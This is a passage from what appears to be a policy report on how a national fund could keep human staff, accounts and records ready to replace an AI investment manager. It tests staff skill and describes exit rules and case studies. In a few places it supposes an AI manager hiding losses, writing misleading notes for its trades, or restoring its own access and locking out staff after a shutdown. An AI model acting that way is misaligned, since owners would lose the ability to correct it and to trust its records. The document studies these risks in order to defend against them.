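Beginners are also bad at noticing what they can't do. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which 95 to 98 per cent overestimated how well they had examined a virtual patient. A fund should therefore use test results, not recruits' own opinions, to decide when they are ready to work unaided.

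The order of training probably matters too. Airbus announced in 2014 that pilots learning to fly its A350 would spend their first simulator session flying by hand, before being introduced to the automation. A fund could start recruits on the manual desk for about a year, settling trades in one country and then in several, and give them access to the AI manager only after they had handled a set number of cases alone. Singh and colleagues report a milder rule at the oil company Shell, which requires employees early in their careers to frame a problem themselves before using AI.

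After that, the job has to offer a path to promotion. A settlement trainee could move on to placing index trades, then to running the manual desk, and eventually to supervising the AI manager or choosing outside investment firms. People in those senior jobs would keep doing their 56 hours a quarter, so promotion would not take them out of the reserve. The fund could also send staff to the finance ministry, the central bank or the custodian for a year or two to learn how those institutions do their part of the work.

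Keeping good people may be harder than training them. Singh and colleagues cite surveys showing that learning and career advancement have become central to whether people take, keep or leave a job. If banks no longer hire human traders, practising trading will do little for anyone's career outside the fund. Staff would have fewer places to take their skills, but ambitious graduates would have less reason to learn them.

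The fund would have to make up the difference with training that is useful elsewhere, such as qualifications in accounting, law or the auditing of AI systems. It could also pay a yearly bonus for passing the unaided test, since reserve staff would have no investment results to reward. Other employers may come to want the same skills. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey of business leaders, in which about half already saw their workers losing skills and more than 60 per cent expected this to become a real threat within three to five years. Several funds, pension schemes and central banks could share a training school, which would give graduates more than one possible employer.

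Other standby professions offer some guidance, though more on how people stay competent than on why they stay in the job. Long international flights carry relief pilots, who take over while colleagues rest and so get fewer landings. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes how they routinely renew their landing practice in a simulator. The FAA advises airlines to give these pilots regular time at the controls too. Relief duty is one part of a pilot's career, and most relief pilots can expect to do more flying later. A fund could similarly include reserve duty in many jobs, with very few people doing it full time.

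Nuclear plants are closer to a fund with no industry around it to hire from. Each reactor operator's licence covers one plant and expires when the operator stops working there, so a plant can't hire an operator from elsewhere and put them straight on shift. But reactor operators use their training every week, while a fund's reserve staff might never be called on. A good record of keeping reactor operators would therefore be weak evidence about whether reserve staff would stay.

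Military reservists and on-call firefighters hold other jobs and train part-time. A fund could similarly pay former employees a retainer to come back and train for two weeks a year. This would be cheaper than employing them and would suit people who had left for family reasons or retired early. They would need to pass the same tests as everyone else. The pool of former employees would run out after a decade or two, because the fund would no longer employ traders who could later join it.

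### Measuring skill with planted errors

An owner can plant errors to test whether staff would notice them. For example, an examiner could take 200 verified payment instructions and introduce an error into 100 of them, such as a wrong account number, an old exchange rate or a wrong payment date. Staff would then check all 200 without the AI manager.

Counting only the errors they catch would be misleading, because a person who rejected everything would score 100 per cent. Gan and Gan therefore recommend a standard measure from psychology, the sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which also takes account of false alarms:

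d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct items wrongly flagged)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. A score of 0 means that staff flag correct and incorrect items equally often, which is no better than guessing.

Suppose the team catches 50 of the 100 errors in a spring test and wrongly flags 5 of the 100 correct payments. Since z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645, its d′ is 1.645. In the autumn it catches 79 errors but also flags 20 correct payments, so its d′ is 0.806 + 0.842, or about 1.65. The team is no better at telling errors from correct payments, and it catches more errors only because it flags payments more readily.

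The owner can calculate the score it needs in the same way. Catching 90 per cent of errors with 5 per cent false alarms requires a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. If the fund can accept 20 per cent false alarms for the first few weeks after a shutdown, a d′ of 2.12 is enough. Both are well above the team's 1.65, so the team would need more training.

A test of 200 items gives only a rough estimate. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 errors and 100 correct items measure a d′ of this size with a standard error of about 0.25. The team's true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.15 to 2.14, so at 5 per cent false alarms it might catch anywhere from 31 to 69 per cent of errors. Using 400 correct items cuts the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms being rare. A test of this size can show that a team is far below the standard for catching 90 per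 cent of errors, but it can't detect gradual decline.

In Gan and Gan's illustration, people who stop practising lose about 15 per cent of their trained skill in one period, which would lower the team's d′ from 1.65 to 1.53. By the same method, detecting that drop between two tests would take roughly 3,500 errors and 3,500 correct items in each test. If each of the team's 74 people checked a different set of 48 errors and 48 correct items, at five minutes an item, each test would take about a day. The result would be an average for the team, so the owner would still need separate tests for small specialities such as wind farm contracts.

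Testing the same people with the AI manager's help shows whether they use that help properly. Suppose the AI manager alone has a d′ of 2.5 on the same payments, and so catches 80 per cent of errors with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If staff with a d′ of 1.65 combined their own judgment with its assessment perfectly, they would reach 2.99 and catch 91 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. (The squares of independent scores add up, so this is the square root of 2.5² + 1.645².) If they caught only 83 per cent, they would hardly be improving on the AI manager, perhaps because they were deferring to it or looking at exactly the same evidence. The comparison is fair only if the AI manager reports how doubtful it is about each payment, since a pass or fail leaves out that information.

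The same test can also show that the AI manager is failing. If the AI's score drops on payments from the current month, it has probably met a kind of work it handles badly, even if nobody has reported a fault. An owner might learn this way that it needs to order a shutdown.

Repeated tests also let a fund measure the survival rate used in the reserve rule. Gan and Gan measure trained skill as the square of d′ minus the square of an untrained person's score. If that figure falls from 2.46 to 2.21 in a year when people had almost no practice, the survival rate is about 90 per cent. After several years of these tests, a fund can replace the guesses in its calculation with its own numbers.

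Planted errors test only whether staff catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Planting wrong account numbers, for example, doesn't show whether staff would notice that the AI manager had been hiding losses. The examiner should therefore keep adding new kinds of error, taken from real incidents at other funds, and also test staff on the unfamiliar work that a shutdown would bring.

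A fund can also plant errors in ordinary work, perhaps one in every several hundred payments, to see whether staff are still checking. The examiner has to block each of these payments so that it can't leave the fund if everyone misses the error. This tests complacency more than skill, and people may do much worse on it than in an exam.

### A timed takeover without warning

The fallback team has to act before deadlines pass, as well as catch errors. The most direct test is to take away the AI manager without warning and time the team's response. The limits below come from the recovery times suggested earlier for a hypothetical $100 billion fund, and an owner should substitute its own.

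| Task | Time limit | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling or taking over open orders | 1 hour | A broker is still filling an order that nobody is watching |
| Producing a list of holdings, cash and unsettled trades | 2 hours | The list disagrees with the custodian's |
| Answering margin calls | Same day | The team pays late, or pays a planted false demand |
| Settling trades already agreed | Same day | A trade fails for a reason the team could have fixed |
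| Renewing currency hedges | 2 business days | A contract expires without a decision |
| Responding to takeover offers and share sales | 2 business days | A deadline passes unnoticed |

Only a few people should know the date of the exercise, including the head of the owner's board and a contact at the custodian. On the day, the examiner blocks the AI manager from sending orders or answering questions but leaves it running, so that it can resume if the team is about to cause a real default. The owner should write down in advance what would end the exercise early, because senior staff will otherwise be tempted to end it as soon as it becomes embarrassing.

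The examiner should also test the team with some members missing, because in a real shutdown some people will be travelling or ill. The examiner could pick a fifth of the team at random and send them home. Gan and Gan warn against drawing conclusions from an impressive demonstration with every resource available.

Surprise takeovers put public money at risk because they deliberately disable a good manager, and a serious mistake during an exercise would be hard to explain to parliament. The owner can limit the risk by starting with a copy of the fund's data, moving on to the part of the fund that people already run, and attempting the whole fund only after the team has passed both. Even then, it should choose the date at random from all working days except the few that would be plainly reckless, because exercises that never fall in the week of a large payment will not show whether the team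 could cope with one.

At least once every two years, the takeover should last a full working week, including a weekend on call. One day is too short because two of the tasks in the table have limits of two business days, and because people make mistakes when tired that they wouldn't make when rested.

### Two organisations that went back to manual work

Real interruptions can last much longer than a week. In March 2019, ransomware locked files at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The company refused to pay the ransom and switched much of its production to manual operation. The BBC later reported that retired workers came back to help colleagues who had never run the machines manually.

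Hydro's smelters kept producing with more manual work, but the division that shapes aluminium to customers' orders ran at about half its capacity in the first days, partly because staff could not get the data they needed. Hydro estimated the cost of the first full week at NOK 300 to 350 million, and losses continued for months. Similarly, a fund's staff would be of little use if they knew how to place trades but not which ones to place.

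Hospitals have had similar experiences. In May 2021 ransomware cut off Scripps Health, a San Diego hospital group, from its electronic patient records for nearly four weeks. Doctors and nurses wrote notes on paper, and the group sent some ambulances elsewhere. Scripps estimated that the attack had cost it about $113 million by the end of June, mostly in lost revenue.

Both organisations lost their computers but kept the people and systems that made their decisions. They also kept nearly all of their experienced staff, who had been doing most of the skilled work themselves until the day before. A fund that shut down its AI manager would usually keep its computers but lose its decision-maker, so it would face different difficulties. The durations are still a useful warning, because a team that has only rehearsed a one-day shutdown has no evidence that it could last a month.

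### Signs that a reserve exists only on paper

A fund can have a full staff list, a generous budget and a thick manual but nobody who could take over from the AI manager. An inspector could start by asking how many hours each team member worked without the AI manager last quarter. If the fund has no records of this, or can only show attendance at training courses, it is in the same position as the FAA in 2016.

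Test results can be suspiciously good. If a team passes every exercise, it probably knew the dates in advance or had an examiner who works for the person whose bonus depends on the result. Staff who approve thousands of payments a month and never question a correct one are probably not reading them, because people who check carefully raise some false alarms. Finding the same fault in two exercises running is also a bad sign, because it means nobody had the authority or the money to fix it.

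An inspector can often find weaknesses in the team by reading the staff list. The same four people may be listed under settlement, currency hedging and crisis management, although they can't do all three on the same morning. Some may have left, or may never have done the job before the AI manager arrived. The inspector should pick five names at random, ask each person to settle a trade and answer a margin call that afternoon, and count how many first try to open the AI manager.

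## Keeping accounts, records and software usable without the AI manager

Right after a shutdown, even a qualified settlement specialist can't help if the custodian won't accept their signature. Capable staff may also be unable to do their work because of software they can't easily change. *Adviser Business Continuity and Transition Plans* (2016), a rule proposed by the US investment regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives an example. When the Reserve Primary Fund, an American money market fund, collapsed in September 2008, its manager had to work out how many shares each investor held. The manager's own software could not price the shares in the new circumstances, and staff could not easily change it, so payments to investors fell behind.

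Shutting down an AI manager could leave a fund in a worse position, because the AI would have been the main user of nearly all the fund's accounts and programs.

### What people need on the first day

The holders suggested in this table are the author's own choices.

| What the team needs | Who should hold it | How the team could be locked out |
|---|---|---|
| Signing authority at the custodian and brokers | Six or more employees, with two approving each payment | The bank's list names people who have left, or only the AI manager |
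| Logins and security keys | Each team member, with a sealed spare set at the central bank | The keys have expired, or the AI manager controls the user accounts |
| A list of holdings, cash and obligations | The fund, in storage that receives a daily copy from the custodian | The only complete list is inside the AI manager's system |
| Signed contracts | The fund's lawyers | The AI manager's supplier signed them, or they end when the manager changes |
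| Market data licences | The fund, in its own name | The licences belong to the supplier or cover only automated use |
| Trading and risk software | The fund, on computers that staff use every week | Orders can reach brokers only through the AI manager |

Signing authority is probably the most urgent item, because a bank can take days to check a new signatory's identity and complete the paperwork. Suppose each signatory has a one in five chance of being ill, travelling or otherwise unavailable. If a fund has three signatories and needs two, there is about a 10 per cent chance that it cannot make a payment. With six signatories, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent, provided their absences are unrelated, which they would not be if they travelled together.

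Adding signatories also increases the number of people who could steal from the fund. The custodian can limit that risk by letting the fallback team pay only pre-approved accounts, such as those of the treasury and the banks that provide the fund's currency hedges. With those limits in place, the fund can keep the team's authority active all year, which avoids the risk that it fails to activate when needed.

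People also have to remove the AI manager's access. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026) reviewed a sample of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025 and found that their access controls had not yet adjusted to AI agents. An AI manager that administered the fund's user accounts could restore its own access after a shutdown or cancel the team's, and so could anyone who had taken control of it. People should therefore hold the administrator rights. They should also keep a list of every bank, broker and system that accepts the AI manager's instructions, so that during a shutdown someone can cut off its access at each one, starting with the custodian.

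The fallback team's software may depend on the AI supplier. APRA found that suppliers increasingly embed AI in ordinary software, where customers have trouble seeing what it relies on. A technician can block the AI supplier's services on the fund's network for an afternoon and see which programs stop working. That test misses programs that reach the AI through another company's computers, so the fund also has to ask its software suppliers in writing whether their programs depend on it.

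The team needs much less market data than an AI manager would use. Closing prices, exchange rates, company notices and the current contents of the benchmark are enough for most of the work of running an interim portfolio, and brokers can quote live prices when the team trades. The fund should check that its licences allow people to use the data and that the team can still open past data after a subscription ends.

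### Contracts that survive a change of manager

Most investments can stay at the custodian when the manager changes, provided the two are independent. In January 2016, 96.7 per cent of the advisers registered with the SEC were unrelated to their clients' custodians. A national fund should require the same separation, so that the AI manager's supplier never owns or runs the bank that holds the fund's securities.

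Derivatives are the main exception. According to the SEC, the parties typically close these contracts when a client changes adviser instead of transferring them to the new one. Some contracts on the standard terms of ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body, let the other side end them if the adviser changes. Under such a clause, the $100 billion fund in the earlier example could lose its $20 billion of currency hedges even if it met every margin call. The owner can avoid the problem by signing the contracts in the fund's name and refusing any clause that depends on who manages the money. Banks may charge a little more for such terms.

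Other agreements can contain similar clauses. The SEC advises firms to check whether the departure of key staff would trigger obligations to clients, investors or trading partners. For example, a company that built a wind farm with the fund because it trusted the AI manager's forecasts might have asked for the right to leave the project if the manager changed.

Lawyers should also record which country's law governs each contract, because a fallback team can't resolve legal questions like this on its first morning. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing in 1998, its manager was in Connecticut but the fund was in the Cayman Islands, and it was unclear what would happen if the fund filed for bankruptcy.

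### Records of decisions in progress

A list of holdings doesn't show which decisions the AI manager had left unfinished, so the team also needs a short record of each one, in a format that opens in ordinary software.

| Decision | What the record should contain | Who outside the fund can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A large shareholding | Why the fund bought it, the intended size and the conditions for selling | The custodian, but only for the number of shares |
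| A large order under way | The amount traded so far, the price limit and the end date | The broker |
| A purchase of a building or company | The latest offer, who is negotiating, what the fund has promised and the deadline | The seller and both sides' lawyers |
| A commitment to a private fund | The total promised, the amount paid, the notice period and the penalty for paying late | The private fund's manager |
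| A currency hedge | The bank, amount, expiry date, collateral and the assets it protects | The bank, except for which assets it protects |

A custodian's records may not show everything a national fund has committed to private funds. An investor in a private fund promises a sum and pays it in instalments when that fund's manager asks. If the national fund had promised $2 billion and paid $1.2 billion, the custodian's records would show the payments but might not show the remaining $800 million. The requests for payment could also be going to an inbox that only the AI manager reads. The national fund should give private fund managers an address that at least two employees check.

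Positions that offset each other are more dangerous. Suppose the AI manager bought $1 billion of shares in Japanese companies that it expected to beat the market, and sold $1 billion of Japanese stock futures, a position that gains when the market falls. The fund's profit would then depend only on how the shares did relative to the market. A fallback team that sold the shares but overlooked the futures would be betting against the Japanese market, and would lose about $50 million if the market rose by 5 per cent. The record has to link the two positions and include an instruction to close them together.

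The records should also cover hedges. A hedge on a foreign building should normally end when the fund sells the building, and ending it early may incur a fee. The record for each hedge should list the fee, any date on which either side can cancel, and how much cash the fund would have to pay to close the hedge today.

Keeping these records for 7,000 companies would take a lot of work, and nobody would read most of them. A team whose interim portfolio follows the benchmark will sell most unusual holdings anyway, so it rarely needs to know why the fund bought them. The owner could require full records only for the largest positions, linked positions, private assets and anything with a deadline, and rely on the custodian's list for the rest.

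### How far to trust the AI manager's explanations

If the AI was shut down because people distrusted it, the team has to doubt the reasons in these records too. Even an AI that isn't deceptive can give a plausible reason for a trade when the calculation behind the trade was different.

Notes the AI manager wrote before a trade deserve more trust than answers it gives after people become suspicious, because it could not have fitted the notes to later events. The fund has to store these notes where the AI manager can add new ones but cannot change or delete old ones. A note may still have been false when it was written.

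Staff can test many of the stated reasons for trades against what happened. Suppose that, according to a note, the fund will sell its shares in a company if the company's debt exceeds four times its yearly earnings. If the debt passed five times earnings a year ago and the AI manager bought more shares, it was not following the rule in the note. If a position is described as a hedge, staff can check whether it usually gained value when the asset it was meant to protect lost value. A note that passes such a test may still leave out the main reason for the trade.

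Checking a random sample gives only limited reassurance. Suppose the fund has notes on 500 positions and staff check 60 of them at random. If all 60 are accurate, staff can be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 25 of the 500 are wrong. But three false notes could be enough to hide a large loss, and the sample would miss all three about two times in three. Staff should therefore begin with every large position that has no market price, where a loss is easiest to hide, and take a random sample of the rest.

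Holdings are easier to check, because staff can compare them with the custodian's records. If the AI manager's list shows 4 million shares in a company and the custodian's records show 3.6 million, the missing 400,000 might be on loan or part of a purchase that has not settled. Staff can ask the borrower or the broker. If neither can explain the gap, staff should use the custodian's figure and investigate.

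An obligation that the AI manager left out of the records is harder to find. Staff can go through two years of the custodian's cash records to see whom the fund has paid, and ask every bank that has a trading agreement with the fund for a list of open contracts. Both searches could miss a guarantee that has never led to a payment. The owner can reduce this risk by telling banks and business partners in advance that no guarantee binds the fund unless two named people have signed it.

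Custodians' systems also fail. In August 2015, the software that BNY Mellon, a large American custodian, used to value its clients' funds broke down. For several days the bank could not value some funds on time, and the SEC reports that some of them used old prices or calculated new ones by hand. Some funds later had to correct their figures. A fund that saves a copy of the custodian's list of holdings every day would at least have the previous day's list to work from.

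### Rules written for similar cases

Regulators have written rules for financial firms that lose an important supplier. Where these rules do not bind a national fund, its owner could still copy the useful parts into the fund's mandate.

The 2016 proposal from the SEC would have required about 12,000 investment advisers to keep a written plan covering five subjects:

- keeping critical operations and systems running, and backing up data
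- alternative places to work
- communication with clients, employees, suppliers and regulators
- outside services that the adviser could not do without
- a transition plan, in case the adviser closed or handed its business to another firm

The transition plan also had five parts. Two required the adviser to explain how it would protect and transfer clients' assets, and how it would quickly produce the information needed to move each account, such as its custodians, positions, trading partners and collateral. The other three covered the adviser's ownership and management, the money it could draw on in a crisis, and the laws and contracts that a transition would affect. The proposal would have required advisers to review the plan every year, but not to test it.

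The SEC never adopted the rule. In 2022 it proposed another, which would have required advisers to vet and monitor their critical suppliers. It withdrew that proposal on 12 June 2025 along with thirteen others, according to the law firm Proskauer.

The 2016 list is still a good starting point for a fund, with one change. The proposal left the departing adviser to write the plan, which makes little sense if the owner dismissed the adviser out of distrust. People at the fund should write the plan and be able to carry it out without the AI manager or its supplier.

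The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding and goes further. Financial firms must have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must let them leave without disrupting their business or harming clients, and they must plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. The contract must provide for the return of data in an easily accessible format if the supplier fails or the contract ends, and must set a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

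DORA requires the transition period to be "adequate" but does not set its length. The period would help in a scheduled replacement, but not when the owner wants the AI manager stopped at once, and it would not have helped when Anthropic's models were suddenly withdrawn in June 2026. A supplementary EU regulation partly addresses such cases. Before signing a contract, firms must consider whether sanctions or embargoes could cut off a foreign supplier. For each contract, they also need a realistic exit plan that allows for unexpected termination, and they must test it periodically.

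In Britain, the PRA's *SS2/21* separates a planned exit from a "stressed exit", such as one that follows a supplier's insolvency. The PRA expects banks and insurers to start planning for both before they sign a contract. They should estimate how much an exit would cost and how long it would take, identify the data they would need first, name the people responsible, and define a successful exit. They should also test the plan as far as possible. The PRA has no preferred method of exit, so a firm may bring the work in-house, move it to another supplier or find some other way to keep the service running.

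The PRA also suggests temporary measures such as escrow, in which a third party holds something (a copy of the software, for example) that the customer can use if the supplier fails. A copy of the AI manager would help a fund if its supplier went bankrupt, but not if the fund had stopped trusting the system. In a 2019 review of insurers, the PRA found that some contracts allowed the insurer to take on the supplier's employees. A similar term might not help a fund replace its AI manager, because the supplier may employ engineers but nobody who has run a portfolio by hand.

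Australia's standard comes closest to a national fund's situation. APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), in force since 1 July, classifies investment management as a critical operation for pension funds unless a fund can justify not doing so. The fund must set its own limits on downtime, data loss and reduced service. It must keep the people, resources and technology to carry out its continuity plan, hold a continuity exercise every year, and be able to leave each important supplier in an orderly way. Its internal auditors must assure the board that the plan is credible.

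The standard lets each fund choose its own limits, although APRA can change them. It also lets a fund contract another firm to supply the necessary people, so a fund could comply without employing anyone who can manage investments. APRA's non-binding *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) suggests that, before choosing a supplier, firms consider which capabilities they must keep in-house. An owner that wants a human reserve would have to make that suggestion a requirement.

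APRA excuses firms from several contract requirements, including terms for an orderly exit, when the supplier is a central bank, a stock exchange or one of a few similar bodies that offer only standard terms. This exception doesn't cover AI companies, so a pension fund that can't get exit terms from one would have to apply for a special exemption or use another supplier.

Firms have been slow to apply such rules to AI. In its 2025 review, APRA found that few firms had tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI supplier. Some relied heavily on one supplier for several uses, and their contracts seldom covered audits or changes to the model. Many internal audit teams also lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, which is a good reason to give auditors checks they can do without understanding the AI manager.

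### A checklist for auditors

An auditor can do each of these checks with help only from people and outside firms. Contact details should come from signed contracts, because the AI manager may maintain the fund's address book.

| Check | The fund fails if |
|---|---|
| Get the list of signatories from the custodian and compare it with the payroll | Fewer than six are current employees, or the AI manager can change the list |
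| Pick two signatories without warning and have them make a small payment | The payment does not arrive that day |
| Ask the custodian and brokers which automated users they accept | Any are missing from the fund's list of access to cancel |
| Get the holdings for a random date from the custodian and compare them with the fund's stored copy | Staff cannot explain a difference using outside records |
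| Ask five banks for open contracts and five private fund managers for unpaid commitments | The fund's records omit any of them |
| Read the derivatives contracts and the ten largest other agreements | A change of manager would let the other side leave |
| Block the AI supplier's services, then have staff value the listed portfolio and place a small order | They cannot finish by the end of the day |
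| Choose twenty large or unlisted positions and open the notes on them | A note is missing, dates from after the purchase or has been altered |
| Ask for the results of the last exit test | There was no test in the past year, or a serious fault has no owner and no deadline |

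## Carrying out the handover

A fallback team that can sign, pay and read the records still has to move the fund into a portfolio that people can run, and later hand the fund to a permanent manager. Pension funds do something similar when they dismiss an investment firm, and much of their method would work for a national fund's listed holdings.

### How a pension fund replaces a manager

The process starts when a pension fund's board decides to end its contract with an investment firm. Russell Investments' *Interim Asset Management* lists common reasons: the people who ran the portfolio have left, the firm is closing, there has been a scandal, or returns have been poor. Choosing a successor often takes months, so somebody has to look after the money in the meantime.

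The board then gives the old manager notice. This is risky because a manager that has lost the contract has less reason to trade carefully. *Transition Management* (Daigneau, Malone and Benham, 2026), a paper from the investment consultancy Meketa, explains that some investors set a cease-trading date shortly before the move. After that date the old manager may not buy or sell, which gives the fund and its custodian time to agree on exactly what the portfolio contains. An owner that distrusts its AI manager should instead block trading before it notifies the supplier.

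Investors changing managers used to tell the old manager to sell everything and send the cash to the new one. If the hypothetical $100 billion fund did that when 60 per cent of its portfolio already matched the benchmark, it would make $200 billion of trades when it needed only $80 billion. It would also own no shares for a while. If share prices rose by 2 per cent in that time, a fund that should have had $70 billion in shares would miss a gain of $1.4 billion.

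A transition manager, a specialist firm that moves portfolios from one manager to another, avoids most of this. It keeps the securities the new portfolio also needs and trades only the rest. It can sometimes match the fund's sales with purchases by its other clients, so those trades never reach the open market.

The fund can hire this firm as an agent or as a principal. An agent trades on the fund's behalf, and the fund bears the risk that the trades cost more than expected. A principal guarantees the total value of the new portfolio and takes that risk itself. Daigneau and colleagues consider the agency arrangement more transparent and often cheaper, but they warn that an agent paid by trading volume has an incentive to trade too much. A fixed fee would remove that incentive.

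Finding a transition manager can also be slow, so some investors keep one under an open-ended contract, and large investors may keep several. A national fund should do the same, because it can't run a tender in the week after a shutdown.

When the permanent manager is ready, it chooses which of the interim holdings to keep. Investors often give it a short period to adjust the rest before they start measuring its results.

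### What a move costs

The standard measure of the cost of moving from the old portfolio to the new one is implementation shortfall, the difference between what the fund earned during the move and what it would have earned had it made every trade at once and for free. The T-Standard, a widely used convention, measures from the closing price on the day before the move begins, so a transition manager can't pick a more flattering starting point.

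The table shows this calculation for the $100 billion fund, which has to sell $40 billion of holdings and buy $40 billion of new ones. The rates are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fees and taxes | 0.05 per cent of the $80 billion traded | $40 million |
| Price impact | The fund's own orders move prices against it by 0.2 per cent on average | $160 million |
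| Delay | With $20 billion still to switch on average, the holdings it wants gain 0.5 per cent more than those it is selling | $100 million |
| Implementation shortfall | 30 basis points of the fund | $300 million |

The delay could just as easily have helped. If the holdings awaiting sale had gained 0.5 per cent more than the ones the fund wanted, the delay would have earned $100 million and the shortfall would have been only 10 basis points. A single result is therefore weak evidence of how skilfully the team handled the move, so the owner should compare each part of the cost with the estimate made beforehand.

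The shortfall also does not measure whether the move was worth making. In an illustration by Daigneau and colleagues, a $500 million portfolio earned 0.57 per cent during a move, while the target portfolio would have earned 1 per cent, a shortfall of 0.43 percentage points. The old portfolio would have earned 1.15 per cent if it had been left alone. After a shutdown, a parliament would probably ask what the old portfolio would have earned. The owner should be ready to answer, and to remind parliament that it wanted to get rid of the old portfolio because of its risks.

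### A firm that closed

When the investment firm AJO Partners announced that it would close at the end of 2020, its clients had to find new managers. Seven hired Russell Investments to hold their portfolios in the meantime.

The portfolios had a tracking error of about 4 percentage points. Russell could have moved them fully to the index, but the clients chose to stop at 1.75 points. Russell estimated that this cost 12.5 basis points, plus or minus 14.2, and saved 34 basis points compared with a full move. Only 15 per cent of the portfolio had to change.

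These figures are estimates from a page advertising Russell's service, so an owner should be skeptical of them until an independent source confirms them. The wide margin is realistic, though. It is larger than the cost, so the move could have made a small profit if prices had changed favorably.

The pattern is also plausible because the first trades usually remove the most risk. A team can start with the few positions that differ most from the benchmark and leave hundreds of small differences alone. Russell reports a similar result for a public pension plan that dismissed an emerging-market debt manager in 2020. Changing 5 per cent of that portfolio cut its tracking error by about 40 per cent.

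Russell gives another reason not to move fully to an index. If the permanent manager will pick investments actively, the fund pays once to get into the index and again to get out. Russell sells the alternative, but the argument is sound. A fund that expects a permanent manager within a few months could therefore move only some of its listed holdings to the benchmark, instead of all of them as planned.

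For the $100 billion fund, a saving of 34 basis points would be $340 million. But the fund would keep a tracking error of 1.75 points, so its return after six months would have about a two-in-three chance of being within 1.24 points, or $1.24 billion, of the benchmark's. That is a reasonable trade if the leftover positions are ordinary, since they are about as likely to gain as to lose, but a bad one if the AI manager was shut down because the owner suspected that losses were hidden in those positions.

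An interim arrangement can also last much longer than planned. One Russell client set up a temporary account to leave a global manager and went on using it for six years.

### Two British pension pools that had to close

The largest recent example of a forced change of manager comes from the Local Government Pension Scheme, which covers council workers in England and Wales. The scheme's local funds invest through shared companies called pools. In 2025 there were eight, and the government wanted fewer, bigger ones.

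In April 2025 the UK government rejected the plans of two pension pools, Brunel Pension Partnership and ACCESS. Their 21 client funds, with about £108.7 billion, had to choose another pool by 30 September, and the new pools had to admit them by 31 March 2026, IPE reported. Brunel was still working normally. It reported net savings for its clients of £57 million in its latest year, and a member of the committee that runs the Avon Pension Fund said he would happily have stayed with Brunel.

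The clients had to choose before they knew what leaving would cost. Avon's committee met on 26 September, four days before the deadline, and Pensions Age's *LPPI considers integrating Brunel business* reported that the exit costs still needed to be estimated. The minutes, Avon Pension Fund Committee's *Investments Update* (2025), record that officers expected "material one-off costs" and hoped lower running costs would make up for them over time, but one member doubted this. Another worried about the staff at Brunel and Avon. The head of pensions estimated that the whole move would take 18 to 24 months and wanted all ten of Brunel's clients to leave together to share the burden of closing it.

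Somerset's fund had already moved more than 95 per cent of its investments into Brunel. Its committee chair, Simon Coles, said much of this effort now felt wasted, according to *AUM at LPPI, Border to Coast and Central swell*.

Two weeks after the deadline, Monro (2025) announced in *Brunel commits to next stage following client decisions over future* that all ten clients had named a new pool. Six chose Local Pensions Partnership Investments (LPPI), and the other four split between two more pools. Brunel promised to keep serving them until they left.

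### What closing Brunel took

Brunel Pension Partnership's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* (2026) put the cost of winding the company down at about £12.5 million: £5 million for staff retention and redundancy, £4.5 million for leaving the staff pension scheme, and £3 million for ending contracts and other closing costs. The total is about 3 basis points of the £42 billion that Brunel's clients moved. It excludes whatever the clients spent on trading, lawyers and joining their new pools.

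Keeping people was the harder problem. Brunel had the equivalent of 74 full-time employees, who all knew that their employer would cease to exist. The company listed its dependence on key people among its main risks, paid a retention bonus in autumn 2025, and offered training that would help staff in their next jobs. Its chief executive wrote that the move would rely on staff's accumulated knowledge. Its chair stepped down after the government's decision, and a new one took over in August. Its chief investment officer had left in January, before the decision, so an interim one was in place for the move.

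Brunel's clients had hoped to keep more of the team. Avon's committee chair said the clients preferred a merger between Brunel and LPPI, and Avon's head of pensions wanted to preserve Brunel's skills in private investments and climate policy. Brunel closed instead. LPPI (2026) said in April that 15 people, about a fifth of Brunel's staff, would be joining it and that it had opened an office in Bristol, where Brunel was based. Others went elsewhere, including one to the Avon fund, as IPE reported.

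A fallback team would be in much the same position as Brunel's staff. Its members would be running a portfolio that was due to pass to someone else, and other employers would notice that they had just handled a crisis. The owner should promise them a bonus for staying until the permanent manager takes over, and a job after that. Brunel's £5 million for retention and redundancy comes to about £68,000 per employee. At that rate, 74 people would cost the $100 billion fund a one-time sum of a little under $7 million, or two-thirds of a basis point.

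### How long the British move took

The UK government first proposed giving a new pool 21 days to start managing a fund's assets after the fund joined. Of the 77 organisations that commented, only five thought that was long enough. Most of those that suggested another limit asked for three months, though many wanted six to twelve. The government's *Technical consultation summary of responses and government response* (2026) settled on three months, in regulations that took effect on 30 June 2026. A pool may take longer if moving an asset in time is not "reasonably practicable", which includes cases where a quick move would be poor investment management. A fund may also stay in its old pool for as long as it takes to wind that pool down.

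The government also made clear that a new pool must be able to carry out its decisions without asking a third party for permission each time, but does not have to own the assets or keep them in its own custody by the deadline. A national fund can use the same distinction, because authority over a portfolio can be transferred in a day, even though changing the portfolio itself takes months.

LPPI had taken on all six of its new clients by 1 April 2026. By 1 July the other funds had also moved and Brunel had given up its licence, according to Brunel Pension Partnership's *Forging better futures by investing for a world worth living in*. That was about 15 months after the government's decision and sooner than Avon had estimated.

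The wider reorganisation took longer. West Sussex Pension Fund's *Border to Coast Joint Committee* (2026) shows that ACCESS was still winding down in late August. Professional Pensions' *LGPS leaders ask for stability to implement reform* (2026) reported that leaders of the scheme asked in October for stability while they carried out the reforms. LPPI was still reorganising its investment teams in November, according to Professional Pensions' *LPPI launches portfolio group to boost delivery for its partner funds* (2026). So the estimate of 18 to 24 months looks about right for the whole reorganisation, although Brunel closed sooner.

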